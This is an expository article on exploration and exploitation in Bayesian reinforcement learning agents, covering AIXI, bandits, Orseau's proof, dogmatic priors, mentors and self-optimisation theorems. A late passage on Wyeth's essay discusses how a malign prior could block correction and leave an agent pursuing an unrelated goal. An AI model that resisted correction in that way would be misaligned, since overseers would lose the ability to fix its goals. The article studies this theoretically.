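# Exploration and exploitation in Bayesian agents, and what a mentor can guarantee

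## What do exploring and exploiting mean for a Bayesian agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Because it starts out not knowing how its environment works, it faces a trade-off between exploiting, which means taking the actions that look best on its current beliefs, and exploring, which means trying actions that might correct those beliefs. Exploring usually reduces reward in the short term, and in some environments one bad experiment does permanent damage.

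A Bayesian agent lists ways the world might work, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as data come in. William Thompson proposed a Bayesian rule for choosing between uncertain options in 1933, and John Gittins found an efficient way to compute the best policy for slot-machine problems in 1979. From 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the approach to every environment a computer could simulate. In more recent work, the agent can leave the experimenting to a mentor, a trusted human or program.

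### The setting

At each time step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action after each history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. The true environment is $\mu$.

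These definitions allow very strange environments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which the reward is 1 when the agent correctly labels the current step number "prime" or "composite", and 0 otherwise. The environments also never reset. Most reinforcement learning research assumes a much simpler environment, a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") whose odds never change.

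Rewards that go on forever can add up to infinity, so the agent gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k$ for the weight still to come at step $t$. The value of a policy is then

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right].$$

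This is the expected average reward per step when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$ from step $t$ on, usually with more weight on nearer steps. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without this division, every value would shrink towards zero over time, so any two values would trivially converge. $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from that history.

How far ahead does such an agent look? The effective horizon

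$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

is the number of steps that hold all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$, it never changes: with $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps hold 99% of the weight, whatever the agent's age. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ the horizon grows as the agent gets older. At step 1,000 it takes about 9,000 further steps to cover 90% of the weight. The difference looks technical, but it decides whether some mistakes count as recoverable.

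Next come the beliefs. The agent considers a countable class of environments and gives each a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$. After a history, Bayes' rule turns these into posterior weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

An environment gains weight by having given high probability to what actually happened. The agent's own actions enter only as inputs, since choosing an action is no evidence about the world. The Bayesian mixture $\xi$ is the average of all the environments under these weights, and the value of a policy in the mixture is the matching average of its values:

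$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

A policy that maximises this quantity is Bayes-optimal. Hutter's AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains every computable environment. Its prior weight on an environment halves for each extra bit in the shortest program for that environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as an idealisation.

Nearly all the theorems about these agents assume that the true environment is in the class, with $w(\mu) > 0$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, regards this as a weak assumption when the class is as large as all computable environments, and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, still rely on it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call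 it implausible for open-ended deployment, because the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. AIXI is an example. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI is not computable and so lies outside its own class, which means it cannot consider a world that contains AIXI. The objection seems right for real systems, but it weakens the positive guarantees more than the negative results, because an agent that goes wrong even when its class contains the true environment is unlikely to do better when the class doesn't.

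Under this assumption, it is a theorem that the agent's estimate of the value of whatever policy it follows converges to the true value with probability 1. Leike stresses that this guarantees little else. The agent may stay wrong forever about actions it never tries.

### One bandit, three ways of acting

An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. Arm B is either a good machine, which gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and 0 on the rest, or a dud, which always gives 0. The agent assigns a prior probability of 0.3 to arm B being good and discounts future rewards geometrically with $\gamma = 0.9$.

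An agent could pick the single most probable model and act as if it were true. Here that model is the dud, at 0.7, so the agent pulls A forever and earns 0.5 a step. A gives the same reward whatever B is, so pulling it never gives the agent evidence about B. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes a general agent of roughly this type, the MDL ("minimum description length") agent. It picks one model by trading simplicity against fit to the data, and acts optimally for that model until the data rule it out.

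A Bayes-optimal agent uses the whole mixture and plans ahead. On the next pull alone B looks poor, with an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 against A's 0.5. But the agent also counts what it could do with the result. With probability 0.24 B pays, which proves it good, and the agent stays with it. With probability 0.76 B pays nothing, and the agent can go back to A having lost one step. The value of trying B once is

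$$0.24\,(0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.8) + 0.76\,(0.9 \times 0.5) \approx 0.197 + 0.342 = 0.539,$$

which beats 0.5. So the Bayes-optimal agent pulls B first, with no bonus for curiosity anywhere in its design. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts the general point this way: the optimal policy selects actions both for the reward they yield and for the information they provide, because that information can earn more reward later.

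Suppose the first pull of B gives no reward. The probability that B is good drops to 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.76 ≈ 0.079. The same calculation now gives 0.473 for another try, less than 0.5, so the agent returns to A and never leaves it. (The break-even probability is about 0.17.) If B is good, there is a one-in-five chance that this happens, and the agent then gets 0.5 a step forever when B would have averaged 0.8.

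The calculation was short because there were only two models and one surprise was enough to tell which was right. When the arms' odds could be anything, the agent has to plan over every possible tally of wins and losses. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another survey, the number of these tallies grows like $h^{2n}$ for $n$ arms and $h$ steps, which is on the order of a hundred million for two arms and 100 steps. Gittins's method avoids this growth for bandits by computing one index for each arm separately. In richer environments, programs usually have to approximate.

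A third way to act is to add extra exploration. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from the posterior and follows the best policy for it, in Leike's version for a whole effective horizon, before drawing again. After the failed pull, it would still draw "B is good" about 8% of the time and return to B. BayesExp explores based on information gain, which is how far new data move the agent's beliefs, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). Whenever the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time, BayesExp ignores reward for an effective horizon and seeks only information. In the bandit, one more pull of B has an expected information gain of about 0.28 bits and a pull of A has none, so BayesExp returns to B as long as its threshold is below about 0.28 bits.

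The literature uses the word "exploring" loosely. The Bayes-optimal agent's first pull of B gathers information, and Leike says that such an agent does explore when exploring is Bayes-optimal, even though the same thesis often treats it as the model of pure exploitation. In a stricter usage, exploiting means maximising expected reward under current beliefs, whether those are the whole mixture or one most probable model. Exploring means acting to gain information beyond what that maximising calls for. By these definitions, the first pull of B exploits the mixture, and going back after the failure is exploring.

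### Traps, recoverable environments and mentors

In the bandit, a wasted pull loses one step's reward and changes nothing else. Some other environments contain traps, which are situations that lower the reward attainable from then on and that the agent cannot leave. In the standard example, which Leike takes from Hutter, the agent faces two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0 at every step forever. The agent can learn which is which only by walking through a door, and then it can't go back to choose the other.

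A recoverable environment is one in which the effect of any past mistake on attainable value fades away. Leike's formal condition compares two histories, one in which the agent has acted optimally all along and one in which it has followed the worst possible policy until step $t$:

$$\sup_\pi \left| \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})] \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

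The bandit passes trivially, since the same arms are always there and the difference is zero at every step.

A less trivial case has two rooms ten steps apart, where one gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. An agent in the wrong room can always walk back, but whether that counts as recovery depends on the discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten steps without reward cut the attainable value from 1 to $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The cut is as large at step one million as at step one, so the environment fails the condition. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, ten such steps at step 1,000 reduce the value by about 1%, and the reduction keeps shrinking over time, so the environment satisfies the condition. Recovery therefore requires the walk back to become short relative to the agent's horizon.

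Another way to deal with traps is to give the agent a mentor, a policy it can hand control to at any step. Handing over control is called deferring, and the agent's performance is also measured against the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues avoid the word "expert" because their results do not need the mentor to be anywhere near optimal. Ebtekar and Cohen allow the mentor to be a human operator or a trusted AI policy. The mentor needs to be trustworthy about the dangers but can be mediocre at the rest. In the bandit, even a mentor that picks arms by coin flip would soon reveal whether B is good, though it would earn only 0.65 a step if B is good. At the two doors, a mentor that happens to know the right one can show the agent what it could not safely find out by itself.

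### Three standards of performance

"Optimal" has at least three meanings in this field, and the results look contradictory to anyone who runs them together.

A policy $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest value under the agent's own prior, $V^\pi_\xi = V^*_\xi$. Whether a policy meets this definition depends on the agent's beliefs, not on the true environment.

Asymptotic optimality means that the agent's value approaches the best value attainable from the history it has reached:

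$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

The gap itself must vanish in stronger versions, but only its average over time must vanish in weaker ones. At every step, the comparison starts again from wherever the agent has ended up.

Low regret means losing little reward, counted from the starting point, against the best policy for the true environment:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right].$$

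The usual requirement is that the average loss per step, $R_m/m$, goes to zero. The loss can also be measured against a mentor instead of the best policy.

The two doors show that an agent can be Bayes-optimal and asymptotically optimal and still have the worst possible regret. If an agent has a prior of 0.6 that the left door is the good one, it goes left, which is Bayes-optimal. If the good door is actually the right one, the agent then receives nothing forever, and its regret after $m$ steps is $m$. From the second step on it is also asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from behind that door. Cohen and colleagues draw the same distinction when they remark that an agent in a trap is finally acting optimally.

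The Bayes-optimal agent that stopped pulling a good arm B meets only one of the standards. It acted optimally under its own prior, but its value stays 0.3 below the best attainable and its regret grows by 0.3 a step. An agent can also have low regret while its value keeps dropping below the best attainable. Leike describes one that pulls the worse of two arms, which gives a reward of 0 instead of 1, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses only 10 units of reward in its first 1,000 steps, but its value falls short by at least $1-\gamma$ at each of those steps.

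By definition, no policy has a higher value in the mixture than the Bayes-optimal one. An agent that adds exploration can at best tie with it under the same prior, and usually does worse, which is a problem for anyone who argues that agents should explore more. In the bandit, pulling B once more after the failed pull lowers the agent's expected value by about 0.027, by its own estimate. Leike gives an example with a much larger loss. A safe arm gives a reward slightly below 1, and exactly one of $n$ other arms gives 1 while the rest give nothing. With $n = 100$ and a safe reward of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe arm and loses 1 unit of reward over 100 steps. Thompson sampling keeps trying the other arms to find the one that gives 1, and loses about 50.

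A guarantee in favour of exploring has to be about reward in the true environment, because the agent already maximises expected reward under its prior. If B is good, the extra pull raises the agent's value from 0.5 to about 0.75. If B is a dud, it lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.45. The agent declines the pull because it assigns 92% probability to B being a dud. A theorem that holds for every environment in the class must also cover the case where B is good, to which the agent assigns only 8%.

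## Why can a Bayes-optimal agent stop exploring too early?

The agent that abandoned a good arm B after one failure reasoned correctly. Economists found this behaviour in simple bandits half a century ago. The problem is worse in the much larger class of environments that AIXI considers. For every prior, there is an environment where the agent stops exploring too soon, and under some priors it never explores at all.

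### The price of information in a bandit

Gittins's index expresses the value of trying an arm as a single number. Put the arm next to an imaginary one that pays a fixed amount at every step. If the fixed payment is tiny, the agent should try the uncertain arm, and if it is large enough, the agent shouldn't. The index is the payment at which the agent is indifferent:

$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

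Here $\tau$ is the step at which the agent stops pulling the arm, chosen by any rule that depends only on the results so far. The numerator is the discounted reward from the arm until then, and the denominator is the discounted time spent on it. Gittins proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal if the arms are independent and pulling one leaves the others unchanged.

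For arm B in the earlier example, the best rule is to leave if the first pull fails and to stay forever if it pays. All the steps after the first have a combined weight of 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so the index is

$$G_B = \frac{0.24\,(1 + 9 \times 0.8)}{1 + 0.24 \times 9} \approx 0.62.$$

The next pull of B has an expected reward of only 0.24. The other 0.38 of B's index is the immediate reward the agent is willing to give up for what it might learn. After the failure, the index drops to 0.33. Even with about 0.27 of that coming from the value of information, the index is below the 0.5 reward from arm A.

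A Bayes-optimal agent can also stop exploring too early when its prior covers more than two models. Suppose an arm pays 1 with some unknown probability $\theta$, every value of $\theta$ is equally likely at first, and $\gamma = 0.75$. *Gittens Index* (2019) reprints values from Gittins's 1979 paper in which this arm's index is 0.6211 before any pull and 0.4256 after a single loss. (This reads the table's entries as parameters of a Beta distribution, so that one win and one loss stand for no data yet.) If the alternative is a sure 0.45 per step, the agent tries the unknown arm and leaves for good if the first pull loses. When $\theta$ is 0.8, this happens one time in five, and the agent then earns 0.45 per step instead of an average of 0.8.

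After one loss, the agent's own posterior still gives a 30% probability that it is making this mistake and leaving the better arm. It leaves anyway because testing the arm further would sacrifice more expected reward than the information would add in discounted future reward.

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies the same reasoning to a shop that can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at either. Each price is an arm. A seller who follows the optimal policy eventually charges only one price, and with positive probability it is the less profitable one. Two shops with identical customers and identical initial beliefs can therefore settle on different prices because their first few customers happened to behave differently. Economists call this incomplete learning, and later work extended the finding to much more general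 sets of actions.

*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) shows that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a general model where Gittins's index gives the optimal strategy. In the example, $\gamma = 0.75$, so everything after the next step counts for as much as three steps' reward now. Information can therefore never be worth more than three steps' reward, however long the agent lives, while the loss from a pull stays the same.

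More patient agents make the mistake less often. For a bandit with Gaussian (bell-curve) rewards, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that the index equals the $\gamma$-quantile of the agent's posterior for the arm's mean, plus an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ thus rates each arm at roughly the 99th percentile of what its average might be, and drops the arm only when that rating falls below another arm's. Upper confidence bound algorithms, a standard family of bandit methods, rate arms in a similar way. The discounting agent's percentile never rises, but these algorithms typically raise theirs over time, so they eventually try a neglected arm again.

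An agent that knows it has exactly $n$ pulls can also weight them all equally instead of discounting. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) proves that such an agent's regret in the true environment is close to the lowest possible, again for Gaussian rewards. So in bandits, Bayesian agents stop exploring too early mostly because they are impatient, and looking far enough ahead largely prevents this. Patience is not enough in environments whose rules can change.

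### An action that starts paying later

Cohen and colleagues give a small example of such an environment. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays nothing before some step $i$ and 1 at every step from then on, or else it never pays at all. The agent gives "never" a prior probability of 1/2. It divides the other half among the possible starting steps, with

$$w(\nu_i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)},$$

which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

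If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 at step 0. With probability 1/4 the action pays, and the agent then collects 1 forever. With probability 3/4 it pays nothing, and the agent can still collect 0.5 from the next step on. The value of this plan is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875.$$

So the Bayes-optimal agent certainly experiments early in its life.

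Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later starting steps had a combined prior weight of only 1/204, against 1/2 for "never", so the posterior probability of "never" is now 102/103. What is another try worth, at any later step? If "never" is true, the agent gets nothing on that step and at best 0.5 afterwards, which is worth 0.45. If it is false, the try is worth at most 1. Altogether that makes at most

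$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

and the agent can have 0.5 without trying.

Cohen and colleagues picked step 100 for convenience. They don't work out the full Bayes-optimal policy, but their bound already bites much earlier. After a failure at step $s$, the probability of "never" is $(s+2)/(s+3)$:

| Last failed try | Probability that action 1 never pays | Upper bound on the value of trying again |
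|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Step 3 | 0.833 | 0.542 |
| Step 9 | 0.917 | 0.496 |
| Step 100 | 0.990 | 0.455 |

One failure at step 9 or later is therefore enough to end the agent's experiments.

Waiting doesn't change this. Action 0 gives a reward of 0.5 under every model, so taking it doesn't change the agent's beliefs. At step one million, the agent has the same beliefs about the starting step as it had at step 101. By then, the change has almost certainly happened if it is ever going to, which makes trying action 1 somewhat more attractive than before, but the bound of 0.455 allows for that. If action 1 started giving a reward of 1 per step at step 200, the agent would still take action 0 forever and get only 0.5 per step.

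### Why experience does not correct the error

One might expect the evidence to win in the end, since the true environment is among those the agent considers. For predictions, it does. The mixture contains the true environment with weight $w(\mu)$, so the probability it gives to any sequence of events is at least $w(\mu)$ times the true probability. Taking logarithms and adding up over time gives a bound on the agent's total prediction error:

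$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big\|\,\xi(\cdot \mid h_{<t}a_t)\big)\Big] \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

Each term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities for the next observation and reward and the agent's own. An infinite sum of nonnegative terms can stay finite only if the terms fade away. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962, in which the probabilities for the entire infinite future converge as well. Convergence of this kind underlies the theorem that an agent learns the value of the policy it follows, which Leike writes as

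$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1},$$

for any policy $\pi$, on histories that $\pi$ itself generates in $\mu$.

The guarantee holds only when the policy being evaluated, $\pi$, is also the policy that produced the data, because the error bound sums only over actions the agent took.

In the example with the delayed reward, if action 1 starts giving a reward at step 200, the true environment has a prior weight of 1/81,204, and the bound allows a total error of about 16.3 bits. The failed tries up to step 100 use up about one bit. From step 101 onwards, the agent takes only action 0, whose reward it predicts perfectly, so the remaining 15 bits of possible error never occur. The agent correctly believes its policy is worth 0.5, but it also believes that nothing better is available, and so underestimates the value of the best policy by 0.5.

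Agents that learn about each other face the same limit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies Bayesian agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. If each agent's hypotheses include the truth, its predictions converge, as Blackwell and Dubins's work suggests. The agents are then guaranteed to settle approximately into a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. Including the agent in its own model doesn't guarantee that this policy is also a best response to the facts.

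### Orseau's proof

This failure does not depend on a convenient prior. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, even in the weaker sense that averages over time. The result covers AIXI, which considers every computable environment. One might hope that such broad beliefs would always give AIXI some reason to keep exploring, and Hutter had conjectured that it was asymptotically optimal in at least this weaker sense, according to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). Lattimore and Hutter call Orseau's result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

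Leike's version of the proof starts from an environment $\mu$ with a safe action and an exploratory one. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2. The exploratory action sends the agent on a detour with zero reward, then returns it to where it was. A detour that begins at step $t$ lasts for the effective horizon $H_t(1/t)$, which is long enough to contain all but a fraction $1/t$ of the weight on the agent's future rewards.

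Suppose that the agent takes the detour infinitely often in $\mu$.

1. Whenever it sets out at step $t$, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, since it will get nothing for almost everything it cares about.
2. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. So at late enough detours, the agent itself expects almost nothing from its plan, and in particular less than $w(\mu)/2$.
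3. But $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every event correctly, so its posterior weight is at least its prior weight $w(\mu)$. In $\mu$, taking the safe action forever is worth 1/2. The agent must therefore value the safe policy at $w(\mu)/2$ or more.
4. A Bayes-optimal agent never picks a plan that it values below an available alternative. This contradicts the supposition, so from some step $t_0$ on the agent never takes the detour again.

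A second environment behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $t_0$, after which the exploratory action always gives a reward of 1. This environment is computable, so the agent gave it positive prior weight. The agent can't tell it from $\mu$ without taking the exploratory action, so it behaves just as it did in $\mu$. It gets 1/2 at every step when it could get 1. The gap stays at 1/2 from then on, so its average over time doesn't go to zero either. Orseau named this the "good enough effect", since the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring.

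Making the agent more patient doesn't help here, because the detour gets longer as the agent's horizon grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a detour that starts at step 1,000 lasts 66 steps. An agent with $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ looks much further ahead, and its detour from step 1,000 lasts about a million steps. Patience does help in a bandit, where it makes the reward lost on each pull smaller relative to the value of what the agent might learn, but in Orseau's environment every experiment takes up nearly all of the future that the agent cares about.

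The theorem rules out a guarantee for every computable environment, but it doesn't show how often a sensible agent would lose out in practice. The proof starts with a prior, finds the step $t_0$ at which an agent with that prior stops exploring, and then builds an environment that changes after $t_0$. It doesn't establish when $t_0$ comes. If the agent gives $\mu$ a prior weight of one in a million, step 3 becomes binding only once the agent expects less than half a millionth from its plan, which might take a very long time. A world that improves only after the agent has stopped exploring is also strange, and most reasonable priors would give it little weight. Rothschild's shop is better evidence about what happens in practice, since it needs only two prices and an unlucky run of customers.

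### The dogmatic prior

In Orseau's proof, the agent may explore for a long time before it stops. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct priors under which the agent may never explore.

Take any computable policy $\pi$, for instance the policy of doing nothing. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary AIXI mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. At the first action that differs from $\pi$, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, a condition the authors call "hell". They then combine the two:

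$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. (The weights may add up to less than 1 in this formalism. After rescaling they are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.) Every computable environment keeps a positive weight in $\xi'$, so this is a legitimate prior for AIXI. It corresponds to a programming language in which the environment with the punishment happens to have a very short program.

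The theorem is that after any history in which the agent has followed $\pi$, the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one under $\xi'$, provided that $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$. The proof takes two lines. If the agent keeps following $\pi$, then $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree about what will happen, and the value is $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, which is above $\varepsilon$. If it deviates, it gets 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so the value is at most

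$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 < \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that expects a reward of 0.05 per step from doing nothing will keep doing nothing, even if another action would give a reward of 1 at every step. It values any deviation at 0.0099 or less, so it will deviate only if the value it expects from following $\pi$ falls that low.

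The agent never tests whether the punishment is real. While it follows $\pi$, the environment $\nu$ and the mixture $\xi$ give the same probability to everything that happens, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged, however much data the agent collects. Only deviating from $\pi$ could change them, and the agent avoids deviating because it believes it would be punished. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' example had at least tried action 1 and seen it fail, whereas the dogmatic agent can be 99% certain of the punishment without any evidence for it.

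Leike and Hutter apply this to familiar tasks. In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI scores 1/3 if its prior is built around a policy that gets every third bit right, while guessing at random would score 1/2. The problem isn't specific to AIXI. In a later version of the proof, Leike pairs each environment with a copy that adds the punishment, so the argument also works for classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture. The main exceptions are classes in which some policy can recover the best value from any history.

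The dogmatic prior is not absurdly extreme by the field's usual measure, since any program for the original machine runs on the dogmatic one with about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ rounds up to 7. Such a change makes little difference to an agent that only predicts a sequence. Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, on which AIXI builds, makes a finite number of errors on any computable sequence, and a different choice of machine changes that number by at most a constant. The predictor recovers from a bad prior because it sees the right answer whether or not it guessed correctly. An agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, so the same few bits can make it lose almost all of its reward forever.

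### Optimal by its own prior

All these agents can be defended on the grounds that they maximise expected reward given what they believe. A critic who says that one of them should have explored more is relying on other beliefs or on hindsight. The dogmatic agent might even be right, in which case a curious agent that deviates from $\pi$ gets zero reward forever. Cohen and colleagues think that giving up on exploration can be reasonable in a dangerous world.

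Leike doesn't dispute that the agent is optimal under its own prior, but this kind of optimality rules out almost no behavior. For any computable policy and any $\varepsilon > 0$, Leike and Hutter find a prior under which AIXI's value is within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's value in every environment. A similar problem affects the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI gets the maximum score if it uses the same prior as the measure, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if its prior is badly chosen. The measure's prior can also be chosen so that a policy of doing nothing scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

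Pareto optimality doesn't depend on a prior, but it can't be used to distinguish good agents from bad ones. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is. If a rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must act differently at some history. There is a computable environment that first reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in that environment, so $\pi$ is still Pareto optimal.

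Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike concludes that no nontrivial, prior-independent optimality result for AIXI remains, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior.

Leike and Hutter consider the bad priors unnatural, but excluding them for that reason requires a definition of a natural prior, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution this method needs doesn't exist. Another proposal is to require that the agent's machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This leaves open how to choose the reference machine.

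Leike's conclusion seems right, within limits. The dogmatic prior shows that Bayes' rule gives no protection when the prior is bad, because the agent can avoid the evidence that would correct it. An agent can be optimal under its own beliefs even if those beliefs don't deserve trust, because this kind of optimality only describes how well it plans. But the example doesn't show that a sensibly chosen prior leads to disaster, and no one would build the dogmatic prior on purpose.

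More recent discussion extends the worry from the agent's beliefs about the world to its beliefs about reward. Cole Wyeth's essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* mostly defends AIXI as a tool for thinking about advanced AI, and counts it as an advantage that the universal prior can express very surprising generalisation, including "malign priors". A commenter objects that AIXI has its goal built in, so the framework misses systems that learn the wrong goal in training. A reply points out that AIXI has to learn how its rewards are produced, since the mechanism that produces them is part of its environment. A malign hypothesis with too much prior weight could "hamper correction by exploration" and leave the agent with a persistent belief in a deranged reward mechanism. Such an agent would still be maximising expected reward, but to an observer it might seem to have learned the wrong goal.

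The reply raises this as a possibility without proving it, and adds that trained neural networks may differ because nobody can be sure that they robustly try to maximise reward. But Leike and Hutter's theorem already gives an example for AIXI, since the policy $\pi$ in their construction can be any computable policy, including one that pursues an unrelated goal. Given the matching prior, AIXI will follow that policy for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ in reward from doing so.

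## When is exploiting alone good enough?

Orseau's proof and the dogmatic prior both rely on a class that contains nearly every environment. In smaller classes, a patient Bayes-optimal agent eventually finds the best policy without exploring more than its own plans require. In some bandits, even an agent that places no value on information does well, because it gets the information anyway.

### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

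A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its value converges to the best attainable value in each of them. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if any self-optimising policy exists for a countable class, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising too. This holds for every prior that gives each environment a positive weight, and the agent doesn't need to know the other self-optimising policy.

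The proof is easiest when value means the average reward over a lifetime of $m$ steps, and the agent plans for exactly that lifetime. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the self-optimising policy and $\pi_\xi$ the Bayes-optimal one. Then

$$w(\mu)\big[V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\big] \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\big] \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\big].$$

No policy can beat the best attainable value, so every term in the middle sum is nonnegative, and no term exceeds the whole sum. The second inequality holds because, by definition, $\pi_\xi$ has the highest average value under the prior weights. On the right, each gap tends to zero as $m$ grows, and so does the sum, because values lie between 0 and 1 and finitely many environments carry all but a negligible part of the weight. Dividing by the fixed number $w(\mu)$ gives the theorem.

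With discounting, the comparison starts from step $t$, and posterior weights replace the prior ones. The argument then divides by the posterior weight of the true environment, which works only if that weight doesn't go to zero. To show that it doesn't, Hutter uses the ratio $w(\mu)/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$, which is the mixture's probability for the data divided by the true probability. In the true environment, the expected next value of this ratio is never above its current value. A nonnegative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive number.

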